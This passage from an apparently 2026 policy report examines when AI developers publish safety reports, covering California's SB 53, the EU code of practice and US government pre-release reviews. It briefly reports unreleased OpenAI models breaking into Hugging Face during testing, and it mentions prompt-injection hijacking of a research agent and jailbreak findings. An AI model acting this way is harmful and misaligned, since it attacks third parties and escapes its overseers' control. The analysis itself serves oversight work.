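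Two months was also short compared with the software industry's convention of keeping a new vulnerability private for up to 90 days so that maintainers can fix it. A bug reported on the day Anthropic published the card could have stayed private for another 27 days after Fable 5 came out. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

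Early publication also let people discuss a general release before it happened. On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of models like Mythos Preview. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later. In the June card, Anthropic called the new cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break and reported attempts to break them by the UK AI Security Institute, bug hunters and its own staff. Readers could then check whether these tests justified the change of view since May. But Anthropic published the card on release day, so the public had known about the model's abilities for two months without seeing the evidence for the safeguards that made general release acceptable.

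Most readers of the April card also couldn't test its claims, because they couldn't use the model. They had to rely on Anthropic and the organizations it gave access to. Some of these were independent enough to be useful. The UK institute, for instance, reported that no earlier model had completed both of its simulated cyberattacks.

### How the released model differed

The model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differs from Mythos Preview in several ways that matter for safety. The table compares what Anthropic reported in the two cards.

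| Subject | Mythos Preview card, April 7 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card, June 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | A "striking leap" over earlier models | Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview; Fable 5 similar to the weaker Opus 4.8 because of its safeguards |
| Behavior in alignment tests | Best of any Anthropic model on essentially all measures | Slightly worse than Mythos Preview |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Catastrophic risk would stay low even with general release, with substantial uncertainty | Below the company's threshold, but a "much less clear judgment"; without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers |

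The April card was a good guide to the general level of hacking ability to come. It was less useful on biology, where someone relying on it would have missed a more worrying finding. It also couldn't describe Fable 5's new safeguards. Even the June card's description of them wasn't final, because Anthropic changed how one of them worked within two days of the launch and revised the card to match.

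Fable 5 therefore still needed its own report. But early publication did leave time for corrections. Anthropic corrected the April card the day after publishing it, two months before a comparable model reached the public. It replaced out-of-date findings from an outside research group and removed a quotation that had come from a different model.

### What attackers might learn

An early report could also alert attackers before software makers have fixed their products. The Mythos Preview card reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, which might encourage attackers to try the same with other models or try to steal this one. But they couldn't use Mythos Preview, and knowing that flaws exist is much less useful than knowing where they are. In its May update, Anthropic gave totals and a few examples, and held back most details of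 its partners' discoveries until users had installed the fixes.

A same-day card can help attackers more, because they can immediately try out what they read on the model. To reduce this risk, OpenAI published a summary of its internal report on GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity safeguards, leaving out details that could help attackers. Outsiders still had enough information to challenge the company within days. The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding some technical details, but it is a weak reason to delay the whole report.

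## California's rule: publish before or at the same time as deployment

Since January 1, 2026, California has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a frontier model. The requirement comes from Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A developer can no longer lawfully release a frontier model to customers and promise to publish the report later, as OpenAI did with deep research. But the report can be brief, and the law covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power. Anthropic has said that most of the models it released in 2026 were trained with less.

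### Who must publish, and what

The deadline is in section 22757.12(c) of California's Business and Professions Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the whole law. The deadline applies to every "frontier developer", a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. In its summary *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the law firm Fisher Phillips interprets the deadline as covering models deployed after the law took effect. Under that interpretation, none of the 2025 launches could have breached it.

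Every frontier developer must put seven facts in the report: the developer's website address, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. None of these is a test result, and a smaller frontier developer could meet the deadline with a half-page report that contains nothing about risk.

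Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their safety frameworks. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Much of what a business wants to know before adopting a model falls outside this definition. For example, the law probably would not have required OpenAI to publish, at launch, its warning that hidden instructions could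 hijack deep research.

A developer can comply by including the required information in a system card. Companies that already publish cards on launch day therefore have little extra to do, though they could leave out the release date, as xAI did in its card for Grok 4.20. If the law covered that model, xAI needed to publish the date elsewhere on its website.

Because the rule requires only summaries, a large developer can meet the deadline by publishing a few pages of conclusions on launch day. It can publish the full evidence from its tests weeks later, or not at all.

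Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only large developers face this penalty, so a smaller developer that publishes late breaks the law but risks no fine under it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for a company the size of Meta or Google it is trivial. A developer that expects to earn more than $1 million by launching two weeks before its report is ready has little financial reason to wait, although it may still want to avoid a public lawsuit.

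### How the deadline survived the bill's revisions

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the bill was introduced in January 2025. At first it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 9, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that added public reporting for the largest AI companies, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The amended text already required a report "before or concurrently with" deployment. Lawmakers kept that deadline in every later version, though they changed almost all the text around it.

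| | July 8, 2025 version | July 16 committee amendments | Law signed September 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Before or concurrently with deployment | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Safety content | Results of risk assessments | Results, the reasoning behind them and any danger thresholds reached | Summaries of assessments and results |
| Revenue above which safety content is due | None set | $100 million | $500 million |
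| Highest penalty | Not specified | $10 million | $1 million |
| Late report | No separate rule | Up to $10,000 if unknowing, with 30 days to fix a first violation | No separate rule |

The July amendments appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16. The committee gave late publication as its example of the mildest kind of violation, which a developer commits unknowingly and which endangers nobody. A first violation of this kind would have carried no penalty if the developer published within 30 days of a notice from the Attorney General. A company could therefore have published its first late report three weeks after launch with little risk of a penalty, provided it could show that the delay was unknowing. Showing this might have been difficult because companies usually know whether they have published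 a report.

The enacted law has no grace period. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes that had narrowed the bill. But the possible fine for a report that is merely late rose from $10,000 or $100,000 to $1 million.

Dropping the rule on late reports also left an ambiguity. The penalty applies to a large developer that "fails to publish" a compliant document, so a company that published three weeks late could argue that it did publish one. The better reading is that the failure happens at deployment, because otherwise a developer could miss the deadline without penalty as long as it eventually published. The law also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and one of its findings is that the public needs "timely and accurate information".

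### What a strict "before" would have changed

Some summaries make the law sound stricter than it is. One bill analysis from the California Legislature describes a duty to publish "before deploying" a model. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, uses similar wording in its explainer *California's SB 53*. Another of the Legislature's analyses uses the phrase "before or at the time of", which is closer to the law's text.

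Removing "or concurrently with" from SB 53 would have made little difference by itself, because a developer could have published its report one minute before releasing the model. Lawmakers would have needed to require a minimum interval between publication and release to give readers time to respond. With a week's notice, the Midas Project could have made its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex before the launch. SB 53 would still have given California no power to delay the release while officials considered the objection.

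A notice period would also have had drawbacks. An early report would reveal the launch to competitors and describe safeguards that engineers might still be changing. Anthropic altered one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of releasing the model, and a report published a week earlier would have been even more out of date. These are reasons to keep the notice period short or allow corrections, but they are weaker when a developer has already announced the model.

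In July, the committee wrote that lawmakers and outside experts could use the reports to "identify imminent risks". The chosen wording fits poorly with that aim, because if a report and its model come out together, the public is already exposed to those risks by the time experts start looking for them.

The law does not define "concurrently". A card published a few hours after the model would probably count, and a fine for such a short delay seems unlikely. A card published the next day is harder to call concurrent. Developers normally print only a date on their cards, so outsiders often can't tell whether the card or the model came out first on launch day.

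### What counts as deploying a model

Under California's law, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The law makes no exception for previews, expensive subscriptions or small audiences. If it had applied in early 2025 and the models had been large enough, OpenAI would have had to publish a report on deep research by the time it opened the tool to subscribers paying $200 a month. Google would have had to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro by March 25, 2025, when the model was still "experimental".

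The law's one exception covers giving a third party access for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the model. Google might have claimed this exception because it had said it wanted feedback. But it would have had difficulty showing that evaluation was the main purpose, since nearly every launch produces feedback and Google soon opened the model to every user of its chatbot.

A trial with a few hundred people who agree to report faults would fit the exception much better. Many beta tests fall between these examples. Whether they qualify depends on why the developer gave people access, which the developer knows better than anyone else. A developer that wants to use the exception could record its reasons beforehand and limit the trial to what the evaluation needs.

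California's definition of deployment is also easier to apply to Claude Mythos Preview than the reporting lag, which can't be calculated for it. Anthropic's partners were third parties that used the model to find flaws in their own software. That looks like deployment under California law, even though only selected organizations took part. Anthropic published the model's card the day it opened the program, so it met the deadline if one applied.

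Use by a developer's own staff does not count as deployment. The July 8 version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule that each company set. The public might have learned about a dangerous model before its release. The final law instead requires large developers to send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and exempts the summaries from public records requests.

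### Updated models and redactions

A developer must also publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The law does not define the phrase, but the codified section, available as Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a report.

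California's rule lets companies set the test for their own updates, which is practical because a fixed rule could soon be out of date. Ignoring the test afterwards is risky, since a large developer that fails to follow its framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that fails to publish. But a vague test is safer for the company than a precise one, because it is hard to show that a developer broke a promise to report "significant" changes.

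Grok 4.6 could count as a new model or a modified one, because SpaceXAI made it by training Grok 4.5 further. SpaceXAI presented it as a new version of the product, with its own name and price, so it is difficult to argue that the change was too small to report. Meta's Contemplating mode for Muse Spark is a less clear case, because it runs several copies of a model together and may not change the model itself.

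Safeguards raise a similar difficulty, because a developer that loosens a filter can make dangerous abilities available to many more people without changing the model's weights. The law defines a frontier model by how the developer trained it, so a company could plausibly say that loosening the filter did not modify the model. A framework that treats major changes to safeguards as modifications would close this gap.

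The law lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A company worried about helping attackers can therefore lawfully redact sensitive details instead of delaying the whole report. Heavy redaction could make a report useless even if it is published on time, but investigators could later compare it with the full version.

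### Models trained with less than 10^26 operations

A model falls under the law only if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations (basic arithmetic steps). The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A model that starts below the threshold can therefore exceed it after further development. If Grok 4.5 was above the threshold, Grok 4.6 was too.

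Under SB 53, OpenAI's obligation to publish a report on GPT-4.1 would have depended on whether training the model took more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI's comparison of the model with o3 would not have mattered.

The threshold can miss models that advance the frontier. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of the computing power used to train them had typically been too high.

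If Kaplan counted operations as the law does, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish transparency reports for most of its 2026 models. The company could still be a frontier developer, because one larger model is enough to qualify. Anthropic published long system cards for its flagship models anyway. A less forthcoming company with equally efficient methods could lawfully release one of the world's most capable models without publishing a transparency report.

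Lawmakers had some warning about relying on a computing threshold. The Assembly committee's July analysis quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which advised using computing power, if at all, as a first filter to find companies that deserve closer attention. The July 8 version of the bill included a finding that 10^26 operations "captures the current frontier", but the enacted law omits it. SB 53 does add a revenue test, but only to separate large developers from small ones, so a capable model below the computing threshold is exempt regardless of its developer's revenue.

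Computing power still has the advantage that a company can estimate it before training begins and plan for a report, whereas nobody knows how capable a model is until they test it. But outsiders can't measure it, and Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that their guesses are poor. Developers often train a model on text that a larger model produced, and the law also does not specify whether the computing power used to produce that text counts.

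California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Lawmakers told it to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. The department can only advise, because the final law leaves changes to the Legislature. The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

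California could keep the threshold and add a capability test. A developer would have to publish a report if its model used more than 10^26 operations or matched models already above the threshold on agreed benchmarks. This would be harder to administer, and companies would dispute the benchmarks, but it would cover efficient models.

### Muse Spark and Grok 4.5

Neither the 20-day lag for Muse Spark nor the six-day lag for Grok 4.5 proves a violation. The table lists what would decide each case.

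| | Muse Spark | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First deployed | April 8, 2026 | July 8, 2026 |
| Full report or card | April 28 | July 14 |
| Known safety disclosure at launch | Conclusions for each main risk | None, according to Park |
| Complies if | Training took 10^26 operations or fewer, or Meta's launch-day pages had everything required | Training took 10^26 operations or fewer, or SpaceXAI published everything required elsewhere by July 8 |
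| Breaches if | Training took more, and the launch-day pages lacked something required | Training took more, and the July 14 card was the first document with everything required |

Meta can reasonably argue that its launch posts were enough. The law requires summaries, and Meta gave its conclusions on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, named an outside tester and described its new framework. To comply, Meta would also have needed to publish basic facts such as supported languages and a way to contact the company. The law allows developers to put the required information in a "larger document", but it is less clear whether several web pages can together count as one report.

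Whether Meta adequately summarized the results is a harder question. It left out its finding that Muse Spark was probably high risk without safeguards. That rating is the most important result of the assessment, because Meta's own framework makes it a formal step that determines which protections a model needs. Meta could argue that it had to summarize the risk of the model it released, which included safeguards. The law doesn't specify how much detail a summary needs, so a court could reasonably side with either view.

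It could also be hard to prove what Meta disclosed on April 8, because the company appears to have edited both posts after publishing the full report. Developers could avoid such disputes by keeping dated copies of their launch documents.

SpaceXAI has fewer arguments. Opening Grok 4.5 to every Cursor user is hard to describe as an evaluation. SpaceXAI's owner, SpaceX, has revenue well above $500 million, and the law counts affiliates' revenue. If the model was above the threshold, the company's best defense would be that Park missed a page containing the required summaries. That page would also have to be easy to find, since the law requires developers to publish "clearly and conspicuously".

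The requirement to publish conspicuously may also matter for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's launch post did not mention the model's card, and Forkast either missed it or found none. Even if SpaceXAI posted the card on time, it may not be conspicuous if people covering the launch fail to find it. A link in the announcement would make it conspicuous.

Meta took longer to report on Muse Spark but may have the stronger legal position, because it published at least some safety conclusions at launch. Companies that published complete cards on release day, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex and Meta did for Muse Spark 1.1, met the deadline regardless of their models' size. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerns a company's separate duty to follow its own published framework.

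### What the Attorney General has done

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has not announced any action over a late transparency report. His lawsuit against OpenAI concerns what happened during testing.

In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. At the end of the month, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. It said the department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws, but did not name other companies.

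Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

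The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If the state struggles to get details of known incidents, it may also struggle to get the training records it would need to show that a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

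The models caused the Hugging Face incident before their release, when no transparency report was due, so an earlier public report would not necessarily have prevented it. In August, OpenAI announced changes that apply before release, including closer monitoring during training and testing. These could reduce the danger from unreleased models whether or not the company changes when it publishes its reports.

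### New York and Illinois

Starting in January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require a transparency report with the same "before, or concurrently with" deadline. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 did not yet require such a report for deployed models, according to the July analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

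Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. A developer that launches nationwide can publish a single report on its website for all of these states, so the earliest deadline among them is the one that matters. If another state required a week's notice, Californians would also get to read the report a week before release.

New York's law will affect enforcement more than the timing of reports. A second state will have its own reasons to interpret "deploy" and "concurrently", and a developer that persuades one state to overlook a late report may still face enforcement by the other.

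## Reports given to governments before release: the European code and United States proposals

California requires developers to inform the public about a frontier model by the time they deploy it. Developers can also inform a government first. In the European Union, companies that sign a voluntary code of practice promise to give regulators a detailed Model Report by the day they put a covered model on the market. In the United States, federal officials tested several models before their wide release in 2026, and the White House drew up rules for such reviews but kept them secret. A government that learns of a problem before launch can press the developer to fix it, but users and outside researchers don't learn of the problem until someone publishes the findings.

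### When the European report is due

The EU published the final code on July 10, 2025. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that helps companies show they are complying with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the deadlines for safety reports. A company must write the Model Report before it places the model on the market. It must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "by the time" the model goes on the market.

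The AI Office may therefore receive the report on the day of release, with no guaranteed time to read it before the public can use the model. If the company also publishes a system card that day, the office gets its information no earlier than the public does, though in more detail.

The AI Office gets the company's safety framework earlier. A company must finalize its framework at least two weeks before launch and hand it over within five business days of doing so, so the AI Office should have it about a week before the model comes out. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached. This gives regulators some warning of riskier models, but no test results for the new model.

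The Model Report must contain much more than most public safety reports. According to the chapter's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the company must include all test results that bear on the model's most serious risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities. If the code had bound Meta, regulators would probably have learned from this comparison at launch that Muse Spark was "high risk" without its safeguards. The company must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, which few companies would want their competitors to read.

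### The 15-day extension

A company can deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must promptly provide an interim report that contains:

- a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
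- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- any information that changes the wider picture of AI risk, such as a new training technique or a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read.

The company can submit the full test results, the samples and the outside evaluators' reports up to three weeks after release. This order is sensible, because a company must reach its conclusions before launch but needs time to write up the evidence. Until it does, though, the regulator has the company's argument without most of the evidence for it, while the public is already using the model.

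The extension is about as long as some of the delays that critics objected to. Meta's 20-day gap for Muse Spark was 14 business days, so a report to the AI Office on the same schedule would have been within the limit if Meta had also provided an interim report. Google took 16 business days to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is one business day over the limit.

### Updates and public summaries

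A company must update its Model Report when it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools and more computing power for producing answers. Meta's Contemplating mode, which runs several copies of a model at once, fits this list better than it fits California's phrase "substantially modified version".

If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to give the update to the AI Office, which may therefore receive it after users have the changed model. For its most capable models, the company must also provide an update at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behavior have not changed, a more capable model is due for release in less than a month, or the model is about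 as safe as one the company has already assessed.

Each update must have a date, a version number and a list of what changed and why. This rule would prevent undated or unexplained edits like those to the Grok cards, but only in the version that regulators receive.

The code is much weaker on public disclosure. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the most serious risks. They can remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The code sets no date for publishing these summaries, so a company could meet every deadline for the AI Office and still publish them months later.

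### Who signed, and what the AI Act requires

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and other companies had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these deadlines. Meta refused to sign, so it had not promised the AI Office a Model Report on Muse Spark.

The AI Act itself does not set a launch-day deadline for a safety report. It requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also keep technical documentation and provide it to the AI Office on request. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Even for companies that sign, the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

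The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act could therefore cover some of the 2026 Claude models that Anthropic trained with too little computing power for California's law to apply.

These duties took effect in August 2025, but SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that enforcement begins in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for those already on the market. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict models or withdraw them from the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

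The code's deadlines have not changed, but the Commission can now impose fines for breaking the Act. Breaking the code does not itself bring a fine, but a signatory that delivers its Model Report late weakens its evidence that it complies with the Act.

### Grok 4.5: a delayed report or a delayed product?

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026 but held it back from the EU. The reason is unclear. The Commission could not yet fine the company under these rules, because its enforcement powers began 25 days after the launch.

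The code's reporting deadline would not have delayed a European launch for long. If SpaceXAI had launched in Europe on July 8 with the full extension, its Model Report would have been due on July 29. It published its public card on July 14. A Model Report must contain more than that card did, but the company evidently had most of its test results by then. The Act also requires other documents, including a public summary of the content used to train the model, and European privacy and copyright rules can affect a launch too.

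Companies also launched products later in Europe before the code existed. OpenAI opened deep research to European subscribers three days after its American launch in February 2025, so a later European launch is weak evidence that a reporting deadline caused the delay.

Still, a deadline tied to one market lets a company comply by delaying the product there instead of speeding up the report. Europeans then wait for the model, while people elsewhere use it without a report. Outsiders would struggle to tell when this happens, because companies can deliver their Model Reports privately. If the AI Office published the date it received each report, anyone could compare those dates with the launch dates.

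### Government testing in the United States

American officials had access to some models before release, mostly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tested GPT-5.3-Codex. On May 5, 2026, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none so that it could measure the models' capabilities. NIST did not say how long any of these tests took.

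CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model gives a rough idea of how long a review can take. On June 16, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. CAISI finished assessing it 22 days later, on July 8, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told officials to design a voluntary framework for such reviews within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) describes the 30-day limit as a compromise between the maximum of 90 days in an original draft and the 14 days that technology companies wanted.

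The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports generally described them as coming before public release. Trusted partners get the model before the public does, so officials could see it well over a month before ordinary users. The 30 days are also a maximum, and a company that gave the government access for only one afternoon would be within the limit.

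The order applies only to models that the director of the National Security Agency designates after a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model that is dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology could fall outside the framework. The order also rules out any mandatory licensing or approval before release.

Officials intervened in two major launches that month, before the framework was ready. The table gives the dates.

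| Model | What the government did | Restricted period |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Barred access by foreign nationals three days after launch | June 12 to June 30 (18 days) |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to start with a limited preview, and tested the model | June 26 to July 9 (13 days) |

The dates for Anthropic's models come from a letter that five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to the administration on August 3. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. The government reviewed the models after release and at first did not disclose its security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. Anthropic had published its system card on launch day, so the public had a long report on the model's safeguards but not the finding that led the government to act.

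GPT-5.6 is a better example of review before release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI confirmed that it had shown officials the model's capabilities beforehand and was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved all of the roughly 20 companies that took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI did further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions.

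The 13 days cover only the limited preview; the government's review began earlier. Giving 20 companies access would probably also count as deployment under California law. If so, and if the model exceeded the state's computing threshold, its transparency report was due on June 26, even though most people didn't get access until July.

After a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. This accurately describes the executive order, but the government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market two weeks before OpenAI agreed to its request. OpenAI had good reason to fear the same treatment if it refused.

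### A review with secret rules

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and discussed it with companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune reported that only participating companies would see the details (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used the word "baffling," objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. On October 13, the framework was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

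Governments have good reasons to keep a classified hacking test secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. But officials could publish the maximum length of a review, their deadline for answering and the appeal process without revealing anything about the test.

The senators asked for much of this in their letter, including notice to affected companies, a chance to present technical evidence and time limits for decisions. A company needs to know how long a review will take to plan its launch and safety report around it. The senators supported government action against dangerous models but warned that customers who couldn't predict when they might lose access to an American model would turn to Chinese ones. Smaller developers also complain about who got to preview the rules. The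 large companies had seen them, but Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left out open-source developers.

### Three proposals in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in when officials get involved.

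Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest rule, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug makers do for new drugs. Developers would have to give officials their evidence before launch, and late evidence would delay the launch. This would make a late report to the regulator almost impossible, but approval alone would not require a public report at any particular time.

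Approval also depends on a regulator that can assess models quickly enough. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* supports mandatory vetting, partly because companies can leave a voluntary system at any time. But the think tank considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for reliable assessments of models. An overloaded regulator would have to delay harmless models or approve some without examining them properly.

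The FRONTIER Act has changed several times. A bipartisan discussion draft from June, apparently its forerunner, would have required large developers to publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The version introduced in July used the same computing threshold as California's law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office, so it would have missed the same efficient models. Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards but would still let the government block a dangerous model.

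According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July version would also have given developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. This deadline did not depend on a launch. The European code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a major disruption of critical infrastructure. Deadlines like these can cover unreleased models, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

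The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see test results as the tests finished, without waiting for a report. They could also raise concerns while only the company's staff were using a model, the stage at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and SpaceXAI released three flagship models in less than three months in 2026.

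Some supporters of the July FRONTIER Act wanted federal rules to replace state rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its deadline for public reports whichever passed.

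### What private disclosure can and cannot do

Reporting privately to a government has two advantages. Officials can act on the information before launch, as they did with GPT-5.6, whereas the Midas Project could object to GPT-5.3-Codex only after its release. Companies can also give a regulator details they would leave out of a public report, such as how an attack gets past a model's safeguards or what they plan to build next.

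A report given only to a government does not help a business decide whether to trust a model with its documents, and outside researchers cannot correct it. The critics who accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules relied on a published system card. If only a regulator had received the card, it could have noticed the same problem, but it might also have lacked the staff to find it or accepted OpenAI's explanation, and nobody else would have known there was anything to dispute.

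Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the government. When officials restricted Fable 5, customers could not tell whether the danger justified the shutdown. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration has in practice created a licensing system and that Congress should require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model.

A government can avoid much of this by treating private disclosure as an addition to public disclosure. A developer could give officials the full report 30 days before launch and publish a version without the sensitive details on release day. Some findings from government tests already reach the public through developers' reports. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex included CAISI's observations about the model, which readers had no other way to see.

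### Publishing how long the checking took

A developer can disclose how much time the reviewers had even when their findings have to stay secret. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies publish two numbers for each new generation of models: the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose scope was fixed in advance.

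The second number would have been useful for several launches in 2025 and 2026. SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5, for example, and METR had four weeks with GPT-5. Those tests were narrower than the review the proposal calls for, but they show how much the time can vary. Readers can't tell how long reviewers had just from the fact that a safety report came out on launch day.

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the time a company spends checking a model with the time it spends building it. They treat the comparison as a warning sign and do not claim that the two should take equally long, because a review's length does not determine its quality. Their main concern is "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or releases a new model before anyone has resolved the important questions about the last one. They therefore want each company to state in advance which checks it must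 finish before taking the next step.

Companies could manipulate both numbers by starting the first timing late or defining the review so narrowly that it ends quickly. Under the proposal, an independent supervisor would eventually do the timing, but until one exists, companies would do it themselves and publish their definitions. A company can do this without a government's permission or its rivals' cooperation, and without revealing what the reviewers found.

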